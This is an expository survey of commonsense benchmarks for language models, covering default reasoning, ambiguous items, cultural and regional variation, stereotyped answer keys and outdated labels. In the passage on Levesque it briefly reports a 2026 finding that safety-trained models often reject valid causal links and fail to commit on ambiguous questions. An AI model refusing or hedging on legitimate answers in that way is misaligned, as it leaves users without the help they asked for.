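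Kirkpatrick and Sterken found much higher scores on simpler yes/no questions. Of the 28 models they tested, most from 2023 and 2024, the best got 96.5% right on the uncontroversial patterns. But most models did not clearly separate defaults from strict rules. Given that cats are cute and Chuck is a cat, it is reasonable to infer that Chuck is cute, though it does not follow deductively. On questions of this form, the models were right 81% of the time on average about what is reasonable, but only 25% of the time about what follows deductively. Many may have been treating "cats are cute" as "all cats are cute", or just answering yes.

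*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine models by revealing one fact at a time in a conversation and asking after each fact whether a conclusion held. A program worked out the correct answers from the rules. On default reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time when new evidence supported a conclusion it already accepted, but only 3.5% of the time when new evidence defeated the conclusion. The open model Qwen3-32B also had a large gap (67 points), which almost disappeared when the model reasoned at length before answering.

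GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that reasons before answering, correctly labeled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but withdrew the conclusion only 20% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to act on a correct judgment. The wording may explain part of the gap, because in everyday English a fact can weaken a conclusion without overturning it. The model had almost no gap on questions about what members of a category inherit, so it can withdraw conclusions in some settings. Sadhu and colleagues did not test people, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken note that people don't always follow the textbook patterns either.

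*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests the qualification problem by giving models the harder job of writing the exceptions to a rule. Each puzzle shows several artificial worlds of about ten objects and a rule that some of the objects break. The model must write one formula that picks out the exceptions, marking as few objects as possible. Batzoglou tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. The strongest usually found formulas that worked, but these marked roughly one more object per world than necessary, and the excess about doubled on worlds the models hadn't seen. When some facts were missing and the formula had to work whatever they turned out to be, it often failed altogether on new worlds.

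Whether it helps to think through the situation first seems to depend on how a model does it. *Think about it! Improving defeasible reasoning by first modeling the question scenario* (2021) reports that models do better when they first draw a graph of what influences what. Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of their better models by 11 points on average, partly because the models started treating exceptions as counterexamples. Qwen3-32B's improvement came from a built-in reasoning mode, which most of those older models lacked.

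These results show how models respond to facts they are given. Most commonsense benchmarks require a model to fill in facts that the question omits, and these results don't measure how well models do that.

### Writing a question with one answer

A short question leaves most of the situation for the reader to fill in. One example, in the style of COPA, is "A wine glass fell off the table. What happened to it?", with the options "It broke" and "It stayed in one piece." Suppose 70% of readers picture a hard floor and 30% picture a thick carpet, and each answers correctly for the floor they have in mind. A majority vote of five such readers will make "It broke" the gold label about 84% of the time. The readers who pictured carpet will then lose a point, although they know as much about glass as the others.

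To repair the item, the writer has to find the fact on which the two readings differ, here the surface, and state it:

| Version | Question | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A wine glass fell off the table. What happened to it? | It broke |
| Rewritten | A wine glass fell off the table onto a stone floor. What most likely happened to it? | It broke |
| Companion | A wine glass fell off the table onto a trampoline. What most likely happened to it? | It stayed in one piece |

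The rewritten question still has exceptions, such as someone catching the glass, and the qualification problem means that no wording could exclude them all. But "most likely" allows for rare exceptions, and few readers would assume a catch that nobody mentioned. A writer can check an item by trying to think of a weakener. The question needs to mention any ordinary detail, such as a carpet, that would reverse the answer, but it can leave out strange ones.

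Extra detail can let a model answer without considering the whole situation. A model might learn to associate "stone floor" with "broke" without considering the glass, just as RoBERTa could often classify an update without seeing the conclusion. The companion question does not prevent this, because "trampoline" is also a clue. Adding a question about a rubber ball that falls onto the same stone floor would help, because the ball stays in one piece and the floor alone no longer predicts the answer.

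Some would object that the original question was better, because it tests whether a model can fill in the normal situation. People leave out what is normal and mention what isn't, so a listener who hears that a glass fell can reasonably assume that there was no trampoline. The logician Hector Levesque made this assumption explicit with an operator that means "all I know is". If all I know is that Tweety is a bird, I should conclude that Tweety flies. A model that always asked whether the bird was a penguin would lack common sense. Some models are already too cautious. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports that models with safety training often reject valid causal links, and that larger models sometimes fail to commit to an answer on ambiguous what-if questions.

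The objection holds when nearly all competent readers would assume the same situation. Hardly anyone pictures a trampoline under a dining table, so a model that mentions one unprompted should be marked wrong. The objection fails when several situations are common, as with tiles and carpet. The gold label then depends on which floor more annotators imagined, which may depend on the floors where they live.

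## How common sense differs between and within countries

Two people can picture the same scene and still disagree about what it means or what to do about it. The classic case for deep differences of this kind is "Common Sense as a Cultural System", a 1975 essay by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz that later appeared in Spanish as *El sentido común como sistema cultural* (Geertz, 1994). Geertz argued that common sense is an interpretation of experience that a community builds up over its history, and that it can therefore vary a great deal from one people to another. Most people instead think of it as whatever anyone learns just by living in the world.

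People can agree on what they perceive and still draw different conclusions from it. Everyone agrees that rain is wet, but advice to shelter from it is a judgment, and some people think braving the weather builds character.

Several of his examples come from E. E. Evans-Pritchard's study of the Azande, a people of central Africa. When a skilled Zande potter's work cracked, he blamed witchcraft. He had chosen the clay carefully, removed the stones, worked slowly and abstained from sex the night before, so he thought he had ruled out the ordinary causes. If he had found a stone in the broken pot, he would probably have blamed his own carelessness, and when a beginner's pot cracked, people blamed inexperience. Potters anywhere would accept that stones and inexperience can cause cracks, but the beliefs about sex and witchcraft are specific to the Azande.

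Geertz also used research by the anthropologist Robert Edgerton to compare how three societies viewed people born with both male and female features. Each society found its own view obvious. Americans reacted with horror and pressed such people to become one sex or the other, if necessary by surgery. The Navajo treated them as a blessing that brought wealth to the household. The Pokot of Kenya thought God had made a mistake, as a potter might.

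Geertz concluded from cases like these that the content of common sense varies too much to have a constant core. He thought that people instead share a way of asserting it, as something natural, practical, plain and open to any sensible person. His evidence doesn't establish that there is no core, because he chose his cases for their contrast and didn't count how many beliefs the groups had in common. One of his own examples even suggests that some content is shared. Some Aboriginal Australians hold that a stream runs where it does because an ancestral opossum dug the channel with its tail, but, as Geertz remarks, they and he agree that the water runs downhill.

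### What varies and what seems not to

The clearest differences are in customs and etiquette. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* that people in China, India and Vietnam expect a wedding dress to be red, while people in Italy and France don't. Visitors bring a gift in Romania, Japan and Russia, but not necessarily in Finland or the United States. Cultural commonsense is knowledge of this kind, which people share widely within one culture but not across others. *Towards an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning* (2020) set out to collect it through rituals, because most societies have them and anthropologists have already compared them.

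Knowledge of everyday objects varies too, though people may not notice that their own is local. For *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding* (2023), annotators in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, labelled the kind of knowledge needed to understand figures of speech. Depending on the language, they marked 34% to 63% of the sentences as needing knowledge of objects, but only 6% to 24% as needing cultural knowledge. The paper suggests that some of the object knowledge would look cultural to an American, who may never have come across the objects. If so, annotators are poorly placed to flag questions that depend on their own culture, because they take the answers for granted.

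Social inferences depend on customs. Someone who sees one office worker bow deeply to another can guess which is senior only if they know how people bow in Japan. Some causal beliefs also vary. Geertz describes a Javanese boy who fell out of a tree and broke his leg. His family said that his dead grandfather's spirit had pushed him because he had neglected a ritual duty, and they couldn't see why Geertz found this puzzling.

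Other beliefs look much more stable. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022) describes some aspects of common sense as fairly universal and contrasts them with social and moral matters, such as how and why people hold wedding rituals. Shen and colleagues give the examples that lemons are sour, that a hungry person wants to eat, and that your biological mother is older than you. People are likely to agree on these because lemons taste much the same everywhere, everyone needs food, and a biological mother must be older than her child.

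But a statement can be true everywhere without being common sense everywhere. Shen and colleagues drew their "general commonsense" from a collection of generic sentences and assumed that it held in every country, without asking people there. One of these sentences is that plants need potassium, which many adults in any country have never learned. Another is that water turns to ice when cooled, which a person in a hot lowland village without a freezer may never have seen. A large shared core of common sense very plausibly exists, but studies of cultural commonsense mostly assume it and measure what lies outside it.

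### Comparing countries

Shen and colleagues tested eight models on questions whose answers differ between China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States, such as which side of a car the driver sits on. Random guessing would have scored about 25%. In English, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 85% for China and 81% for India and the United States, but only 53% for Kenya and 44% for Iran. Scores were usually lower when the questions were asked in the country's own language. For example, GPT-3.5 scored 57% for Kenya in English and 38% in Swahili.

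They also tested whether models default to one culture by giving them statements such as "Accidents can happen to anyone" and asking in which of the five countries each was most likely to be true. Any answer was acceptable, so a model with no default should have spread its choices evenly. Across all the models, they chose the United States 6.8 times as often as Kenya and 2.7 times as often as the second most common choice.

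A forced choice like this shows which country a model associates with ordinary life, but not whether the model treats ordinary life as different in other countries. When asked whether general statements were true in a named country, GPT-4 labelled 87% or 88% of them true, whichever country was named. Meta's smallest Llama 2 model labelled 43% of the statements true for the United States, but only 26% to 32% of the same statements true for the other four countries. Newer models have long since replaced these, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

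CulturalBench (2025) covers far more places. It has 1,696 human-written questions about 45 regions of the world, on subjects from food to etiquette, according to *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025). People answer about 92% correctly. Leading models at the time scored roughly 30% to 60% on the harder version, and did worst on questions about the Middle East, North Africa and parts of South America. They also struggled with questions that have several right answers. For example, a model might name only chopsticks when asked which utensils Chinese people usually use, though spoons and forks are also correct.

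In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead had a model write the cultural knowledge. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for if–then statements about daily life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, covering 65 subjects such as breakfast, weddings and pregnancy. For each country, two native speakers judged whether samples of the statements were correct and whether they were specific to that country.

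| Country | Language of the statements | Correct | Specific to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | English | 97% | 40% |
| China | English | 87% | 81% |
| China | Chinese | 85% | 59% |
| Egypt | English | 89% | 57% |
| Egypt | Modern Standard Arabic | 83% | 13% |
| Japan | English | 88% | 73% |
| Japan | Japanese | 83% | 56% |
| Indonesia | English | 81% | 40% |
| Indonesia | Indonesian | 71% | 42% |

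Tonga and colleagues take this as evidence that models express cultural knowledge best in English. In the Egyptian case, Modern Standard Arabic could also have steered the model towards statements that fit many countries, because it is the formal language of the whole Arab world, not what Egyptians speak at home.

The gap between the last two columns is also relevant to the shared core. The model was asked for local culture, yet many of its statements were correct but not specific to the country. This is partly because the model's output is bland, but it also suggests that much of ordinary life, even at breakfasts and weddings, isn't distinctive to one country.

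### Five regions of India

All of these comparisons assign one answer to each country. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) tests that assumption with INDICA, a benchmark about everyday life in India that divides the country into North, South, East, West and Central regions. The paper describes INDICA as the first benchmark of its kind for India. IndoCulture (2024) had already compared regions within a country, covering eleven Indonesian provinces.

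The researchers chose eight areas of life from a standard anthropological classification, including food, clothing, festivals, money and traffic. They used GPT-4 to help draft questions from hand-written examples, then removed the vague and repetitive ones. This left 611 questions, such as "What is the most common gift given to new parents?"

Five people from each region, recruited online, answered every question in their own words. Each had spent most of their life there. If at least four of the five gave equivalent answers, that answer became the region's gold label. Otherwise, the region had no gold label for that question. GPT-4o made a first judgment about which answers matched, and two people checked every case. They overruled it on 8% of the decisions within regions and 29% of the comparisons between pairs of regions.

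For 515 questions, at least one region had a gold label. These yielded 1,630 labels in all, an average of about three regions per question. Only 132 questions had a label in all five regions, and on 52 of those the five labels matched. The headline figure of 39.4% is 52 out of 132, and other denominators give very different figures:

| Questions counted | Number | Share on which all five regions agreed |
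|---|---|---|
| With a label in every region | 132 | 39.4% |
| With a label in at least one region | 515 | 10.1% |
| All those asked | 611 | 8.5% |

The published rates for each area of life range from 1.8% for festivals and rituals to 22.6% for traffic. All are below 39.4%, which would be impossible if they were shares of the same 132 questions. They fit the larger denominator. For example, there are 109 questions about festivals, and 1.8% of 109 is two questions. So the overall figure to compare them with is 10%.

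Neither 39.4% nor 10% is simply the right answer. The lower figure counts a question against national agreement even when a region merely failed to agree with itself, and with panels of five that happens easily. Suppose that 80% of people in every region would give the same answer to a question. The chance that at least four of the five people on a panel give it is

5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.74,

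and the chance that this happens in all five regions is 0.74⁵, or about 22%. That is close to the share of INDICA's questions that had a label everywhere, 132 out of 611. So even if the whole country had the same customs, small panels could leave most questions without five labels.

However, small panels are a poor explanation for the 80 questions on which the five labels differed. If only 20% of a region's people hold some other view, the chance that four of five panellists will share it is less than 1%. Most of these mismatches must come from real differences or from how the researchers compared the answers.

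Some of the differences are real. For games at a harvest festival, South India's answer was jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, and Central India's was flying kites. But the matching rule was so strict that it counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers about festive clothing. It also counted jewelry, the North's gift for new parents, as different from bangles, the South's gift, even though bangles are a kind of jewelry.

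Requiring all five regions to match also makes India look more divided than comparing two regions at a time. Among questions with labels for both regions, agreement ranged from 60% (South and East) to 68% (North and Central). The researchers chose questions about cultural practices, so the results don't show how much of common sense as a whole varies within India.

### How models did on the Indian questions

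Madhusudan and colleagues then put the questions to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the first test, each question named the region, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" The models answered each question 30 times in free text, and Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers. Depending on the model, only 13.4% to 20.9% of answers were fully correct, and another 61% to 75% were partly correct. Counting each partly correct answer as half a point, the models scored between 49.5% and 52.6%.

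The low rate of full marks doesn't mean that the models knew little about India. Of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 lost marks for saying too much and only one for saying too little. The gold label for colours to avoid in West India was black on auspicious holidays. Models added mourning periods, the new moon and particular weekdays, which may well matter to some people there even if four of the five panellists didn't mention them. CulturalBench penalises a model for leaving out the spoons and forks, while INDICA penalises it for adding details, so a tendency to give more detail can raise a model's score on CulturalBench and lower it on INDICA.

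The second test did not specify a region. It used 79 questions on which at least three regions had different answers, and offered those answers as options without saying where they came from. A model that favoured no region would have chosen each region's answer about 20% of the time. All eight models favoured Central India, choosing its answers 25% to 29% of the time, and North India, at 22% to 26%. Based on the exact rates expected from the options available, they chose Central India's answers 25% to 46% more often than expected and North India's 14% to 32% more often. Most models chose answers from the East and West less often than expected.

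Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the cause is the amount of Hindi text on the web and the reach of Hindi films, since Hindi is the main language of the North and Centre. This is plausible, though they didn't test it. A 20% share for every region may also be the wrong standard, because the regions don't have equal populations and the best guess about an unspecified Indian family is whatever most Indian families do. Overlapping options could distort the result too. On the question about new parents, a model that picks "jewelry" over "bangles" is counted as favouring the North, when it may have picked "jewelry" only because it is the safer, broader answer.

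### Where a culture stops

A region, like a country, may be too large a unit. South India alone includes speakers of Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, with different food and festivals, and Madhusudan and colleagues say that religion, caste, gender and city or village life probably matter within each region. In their data, across five regions and 611 questions, four out of five people agreed only 53% of the time. Vague questions must account for part of this, but even a regional answer key would have had nearly half its entries blank. The panellists were online and spoke English, so a wider sample might have agreed less.

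Researchers haven't settled on a better unit than the country for comparing common sense across cultures. Shen and colleagues concede that a country may not be the best indicator of culture. *mCSQA* (2024), which presents a multilingual dataset modelled on CommonsenseQA, treats the native speakers of a language as the unit instead, and acknowledges that common sense also varies between individuals. According to Plum and colleagues, a survey of more than 90 papers on culture in language models found none that explicitly defined culture.

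Groups of people still share commonsense beliefs, but the size of the group depends on the belief. Respondents from all five Indian regions agreed that tinted car windows are not allowed, because traffic law is largely national. Other knowledge may be shared only within one state, such as a harvest game, within a religion, such as a wedding custom, or within a single office, such as how to greet the boss. Everyone belongs to several such groups at once. A benchmark maker can therefore ask how large a group shares the answer to each question, without first dividing people into cultures. This requires a record of how many people gave each answer and where they lived, which a single gold label leaves out.

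### When an answer key becomes a stereotype

Some cultural answer keys already contain stereotypes. In one test item that Shen and colleagues took from an automatic web collection, the gold label for the nationality that spends a lot of money on clothes every year is "Americans". As they point out, the sentence could describe people in many countries, and a model can only answer correctly by knowing what writers on the web like to remark about Americans. A neighbouring item, about the country where Ayurveda is a traditional system of medicine, has an answer Indians themselves would give.

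Getting answers from insiders helps, but it doesn't solve the problem, because a true statement about a group can still mislead about a person. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?*, built a Japanese benchmark around this difficulty. It pairs questions that are identical except for one sentence. In one pair, Sato and Suzuki are a man and a woman who are dating, and the question is which of them is the woman:

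- In the cultural version, Sato celebrated Shichi-go-san at the ages of three and seven. This is a festival for girls of those ages and boys of five, so the right answer is Sato.
- In the bias version, Suzuki was violent towards Sato. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that answers "Sato" has relied on a stereotype.

The 66 pairs cover age, gender and rank. A pair was kept if at least three of four Japanese crowd workers judged its cultural version plausible and its bias version stereotypical.

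The researchers tested ten models, then tried to reduce their bias, mostly by adding instructions to avoid stereotypes. The models that became less biased tended to get worse at the cultural questions. In the worst case, accuracy fell to a quarter of its original value. Across all the models and instructions, the reduction in bias and the loss of accuracy had a correlation of 0.61. Scores on JCommonsenseQA, a general Japanese test, barely changed in most cases.

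At least part of this could be caution rather than lost knowledge. "Unknown" is the right answer to every bias question but to only a few of the cultural ones, so a model that says "unknown" more often will look both less biased and less knowledgeable. JCommonsenseQA has no "unknown" option, as Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge, so extra caution could hardly lower a model's score on it.

The pairs also show how hard the line is to draw. The festival has a rule about age and sex, and the inference from it is nearly certain. But to answer another cultural question correctly, a model must infer that if Suzuki bows deeply when Sato walks in, Sato is the senior of the two. That is a default with obvious exceptions, such as when Suzuki is apologizing. The inference about the violent partner is also a default, and it could be right more often than not. The difference between these two defaults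 lies partly in the harm they do. A wrong guess about rank causes some embarrassment, while a habit of guessing who is violent from a person's sex does harm even when the guess is often correct. The people who write an answer key have to make that moral judgment themselves, because agreement among annotators doesn't settle it.

People also fit national descriptions less neatly than language models do. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) compared questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions that models wrote when told to imagine coming from those countries. The study was about curiosity, not common sense. On measures of style, such as how open-ended or ambiguous a question was, the models' questions varied less than half as much as the people's. One model, speaking as a French person, asked what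 role public holidays play in French society, which sounds more like a tourist's question.

Borah and colleagues then checked seven textbook generalisations, such as that Western societies are more individualist than Asian ones, against questions people had posted on an anonymous website. The questions fitted two of the generalisations, contradicted one and gave mixed results on the other four. The website's users aren't a fair sample of a nation, and the researchers had to translate many of the questions. Still, a benchmark that took its correct answers from these generalisations would have marked many of these users wrong about their own countries.

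### Common sense or cultural facts

Naming the region in a cultural question removes the ambiguity but also changes what the question tests. A woman from Chennai knows what people there give new parents because she has visited new parents, so for her the answer is common sense. Someone in Norway would have to look it up, which makes it what Do and colleagues call referenced knowledge. *mCSQA* places content that is too specialised outside common sense and asks for questions that are general among native speakers. That rule sorts questions by what local people know, but it doesn't change the task for a language model, which learned about Chennai and Oslo in the same way, from text.

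Some of INDICA's questions, such as whether tinted windows are legal, would fit in a reference book. The question about gifts is a better candidate for common sense, and there are at least three ways to ask it. The first two versions below come from INDICA, and the third is invented.

| Version | Question | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| No place | What is the most common gift given to new parents? | Which place the model assumes |
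| Named place | In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents? | Whether the model knows a fact about South India |
| Place in a scene | A couple in Chennai have just had a baby. An aunt arrives with a small box. What is probably in it? | Whether the model knows the fact and sees that it matters here |

Most commonsense benchmarks use the first version. Madhusudan and colleagues complain that CommonsenseQA, Social IQa and similar tests present answers that vary by culture as universal, and that most of the tests' annotators were Western. The complaint is fair for questions about manners and gifts, but not for questions like the one in COPA about the broken toe.

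The third version comes closest to how people use common sense, since nobody tells them which custom is about to matter. But a wrong answer could mean either that the model doesn't know the custom or that it failed to apply it. NormAd, a set of about 2,600 short stories about social norms in 75 countries, includes a test that separates these by giving the model the custom. Plum and colleagues report that even when models were given the relevant norm, the best one judged only about 82% of the stories correctly, compared with 95% for people. That model, Mistral-7B, is small and old by now. The models also did better on stories in which people followed the norm than on those in which someone broke it, so knowing the norm was not enough for them to recognize when a character had been rude.

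## How common sense changes over time

Customs in the same place can change over time. The usual gift for new parents in a town may have changed since 1980, so a question about it should specify a date as well as a place. A commonsense belief is time-sensitive if people accept it in one period but not in another.

Time-sensitivity is different from temporal commonsense, which is knowledge of how long events usually last, how often and when they happen, what comes before or after them, and whether a state will last. *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) introduced MC-TACO, a test of this knowledge with 1,893 questions. In one question, the model must judge how long a company chairman spoke when he commented on a deal. Thirty minutes and one hour are plausible answers, but twenty seconds and nine hours are not.

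Four crowd workers judged each candidate answer, and Zhou and colleagues kept only those on which all four agreed. An expert working alone on 100 of the questions still got every candidate right on only 76% of them. Zhou and colleagues expected the expert to score below 100%, because common sense is what most people agree on and any one person will sometimes disagree. The best model of the time scored 43% on the full test.

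*An Overview Of Temporal Commonsense Reasoning and Acquisition* (Wenzel and Jatowt, 2023) separates temporal commonsense from dated facts. Knowing that a presidential term lasts years rather than minutes is temporal commonsense, but knowing who was US president in 2009 is not. Typical durations can also go out of date. Crossing the Atlantic took weeks in 1800 and takes hours now, so a question about how long the crossing takes would test temporal commonsense, but its answer would depend on the date.

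### Three kinds of change

Beliefs sometimes change because the world does, as in Cui and colleagues' example of candles and electric bulbs. The old belief about candles was not a mistake, and it still holds during a power cut.

Norms also change. Most people in a country may think that a married woman should stay at home, and forty years later most may disagree. A survey can show what people approved of in each period, but not which generation was right.

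In the third kind of change, a scientific finding becomes common belief. Few people in 1900 connected smoking with lung cancer, and now most adults do, although smoking was just as dangerous then.

The best-known example of time-sensitivity in Cui and colleagues' survey, the belief in an Earth-centred universe, belongs to this third kind. The belief changed, but the Earth had always orbited the Sun. If annotators in 1400 had labelled the belief true, their label would have been wrong even then, and adding "in 1400" to the question would not have made it right. The example therefore shows that a whole society can share a false belief at least as clearly as it shows that common sense changes. Cui and colleagues also date the change too early. They describe the Earth's motion as counterintuitive before the 14th century, but Copernicus did not publish his Sun-centred system until 1543, and most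 people still found it strange long afterwards.

Even now, not everyone believes that the Earth goes round the Sun. In a 2012 survey for the US National Science Foundation, about 26% of American adults did not give that answer. On Whiting and Watts's scale, that is a consensus of 48%, well below the score for the claim that experience is imperative to run a country. The two scores come from different groups of people, so the comparison is rough, but people can evidently agree less on a textbook fact than on an opinion.

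### One question about men and women since 1977

The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, has asked since 1977 whether it is much better for everyone if the man achieves things outside the home and the woman looks after home and family. The survey's documentation page for this item, *fefam*, lists the number of people who gave each answer. Among those who either agreed or disagreed, the share who agreed was:

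| Year | Agreed |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 66% |
| 1986 | 48% |
| 1996 | 38% |
| 2006 | 36% |
| 2018 | 26% |
| 2021 | 20% |
| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 30% |

These percentages are unweighted, so they don't correct for groups that the survey over- or under-represents. The survey also moved largely online in 2021, which may partly explain that year's low figure.

The change is large enough to reverse a benchmark's gold label. A majority vote among five randomly chosen respondents would have labelled the statement as true about 78% of the time in 1977, about 6% in 2021 and about 17% in 2024.

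The recent rise also shows that norms don't always move in one direction. The Council on Contemporary Families (2017) reported an earlier reversal, in which Americans aged 18 to 25 were more conservative on a few of the survey's questions about gender in 2014 than people of that age had been in 1994.

A related survey item concerns cause and effect. *Attitudes on Women's Roles in the Home* (Allred, 2018) reports that about half of American adults in 1986 thought a preschool child was likely to suffer if the mother worked. By 2016 only 28% did, with most of the drop in the last ten years. Over the same three decades, the share of mothers of preschool children in the labour force rose from slightly more than half to nearly two-thirds. People may have changed their minds because they saw more such families, came to approve of working mothers, or heard about research. The survey can't separate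 these explanations, and all three could have contributed.

Neither belief was close to universal even at its peak. Survey organisations tend to repeat questions that divide people, and they rarely ask about things nearly everyone agrees on, such as whether being hit by a dropped hammer hurts. Long survey series therefore probably exaggerate how fast common sense as a whole changes.

### How often the most common answer changes

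*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) measured change across many more questions and countries. It used 408 questions that two international survey programmes asked repeatedly between 1985 and 2022, on subjects such as religion, trust and the environment. For each question and country, it paired an older survey with a recent one, giving 10,360 pairs from 72 countries.

They measured how far opinion had moved along the answer scale. For a question with *K* ordered options, let *F*(*k*) be the share of people who chose option *k* or an earlier one. The shift is

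*d* = Σ |*F*new(*k*) − *F*old(*k*)| / (*K* − 1),

where the sum runs over the options from 1 to *K* − 1. It is 0 if the spread of answers stayed the same and 1 if everyone moved from one end of the scale to the other.

In Bangladesh, for example, surveys in 1996 and 2018 asked whether army rule was a good way to govern the country:

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% |
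| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% |

The shift is (0.121 + 0.322 + 0.313) / 3, or about 0.25. Saha and colleagues class a shift of 0.20 or more as very strong, and only 4% of the pairs reached that level. In a quarter of the pairs, opinion hardly moved (a shift of 0.03 or less).

Support for army rule in Bangladesh rose from 7% to 39%, but "very bad" was still the most common answer in 2018, so a gold label based on the most common answer would not have changed. The most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the pairs with a shift above 0.03. In the stable pairs, it changed 8.5% of the time, usually because two answers had been nearly tied. At these rates, an answer key from the older surveys would be out of date for about a quarter of the pairs. However, the pairs cover attitudes, and Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their data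 leave out everyday customs.

They also asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3, to predict the percentages for each year. The models often came close for one of the two years but rarely predicted the change between them. For 80% to 87% of the pairs that had shifted, both of a model's predictions were closer to the same year's survey. When the question gave no year, the models' predictions matched the newest survey best only 46% to 48% of the time. Many questions had more than two surveys, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the models were biased toward older answers. With four surveys, an even split would make the newest one the best match only 25% of the time.

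*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared models with survey data on how countries' broad cultural values had changed. The models usually got the direction of change right, with a median agreement between 0.71 and 0.89 depending on the model. But they also showed change in countries where the surveys had found little, so they may have been applying one general trend to every country.

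### How answer keys and models go out of date

Most research on ageing benchmarks concerns changing facts, such as who holds an office, rather than common sense. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about which country has the most people. The gold label in a 2023 test is China, but the correct answer is now India, so a model with current knowledge is marked wrong.

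Jiang and colleagues studied five tests of factual knowledge. They used a language model to find the time-sensitive questions, searched the web for the current answers in July 2025, and compared these answers with the gold labels and with the answers of eight models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives their results, with GPT-4o-mini as the example model. The last two columns are their rates multiplied by the share of time-sensitive questions.

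| Test | Time-sensitive questions | Of these, outdated | Outdated in the whole test | Points GPT-4o-mini loses for current answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% | 2.4 |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% | 4.5 |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% | 2.5 |

Two of the figures for outdated labels look wrong. The Natural Questions figure implies that GPT-4o-mini knew the current answer to nearly every question whose answer had changed, yet it gave the current answer to only 37% of the time-sensitive questions. On BoolQ, it gave the current answer to 78% of the time-sensitive questions, so if 64% of the labels were outdated, it should have lost credit for a current answer on at least 42% of those questions. The reported figure is 17%. Both suspect figures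 match another model's accuracy on the same test to two decimal places, so they may be copying errors. The web search was only about 90% accurate, which probably inflates the other figures somewhat.

Despite these doubts, the table suggests that only a small part of each test is out of date. A loss of two to four points can still change the ranking of models with close scores, and the models that know the most current answers lose the most points.

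An old test can also cause a model to return to outdated answers. BoolQ provides a passage with each question, and when Jiang and colleagues included the passages, the models' answers moved closer to the outdated labels.

Models go out of date too, because their training text ends. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a fact had changed since a model's training ended. They asked six models 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, such as who led a government, coached a team or owned a company. The models' training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024, and the record of correct answers ran to April 2026.

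Existing checks, including measures of the model's confidence, identified the changed facts little better than chance. Elbadry and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity. Given one question about a fact that had changed and one about a fact that hadn't, it ranked the changed one higher 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Checking only the fifth of answers that the classifier ranked highest would catch 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 45% for a check based on the model's uncertainty. It is unclear whether this would work for customs, which seldom change on a particular date.

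Another problem is that training text mixes different periods. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) describe an averaging effect. When some training articles have LeBron James playing for the Cavaliers and others have him playing for the Lakers, a model may end up with little confidence in either answer. To counter this, they put the year in front of each news article during training. This raised the score on questions whose answers change over time from 28.1 to 29.6 out of 100 for the years the articles covered, and from 19.8 to 22.2 for the two years after. The same mixing must affect what models learn about customs, since the training text includes old novels with candles and new ones with lamps.

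Few studies have directly measured how commonsense answer keys go out of date, partly because test makers tend to assume that they don't. In *ChroKnowledge*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2024) put 24,788 commonsense facts in a "time invariant" category, along with mathematics, for a benchmark of changing knowledge. Zhang and Wan write in *Datasheet for SITUATEDGEN* that commonsense statements are usually "not changing over time", although in their test models have to write sentences that depend on a time or place.

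It is reasonable to assume that labels will stay correct for much of the shared core of common sense, such as the fact that dropping a hammer on a toe hurts. The PIQA item about making an outdoor pillow from a trash bag would have puzzled someone in 1900, before plastic bags existed, but its label has not gone out of date since 2019. Labels for items about phones, payment, work or manners are more likely to go out of date.

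### Dates, periods and reviews

The easiest remedy is to record when annotators wrote and checked the labels. Zhang and Wan do this for their dataset as a whole, stating that they built it in 2022 from sources published between 2018 and 2021. Dating each item would be more useful, because the date would stay with the item if someone copied it into a later benchmark. Users could then see which period a label describes, although the date wouldn't correct an old label.

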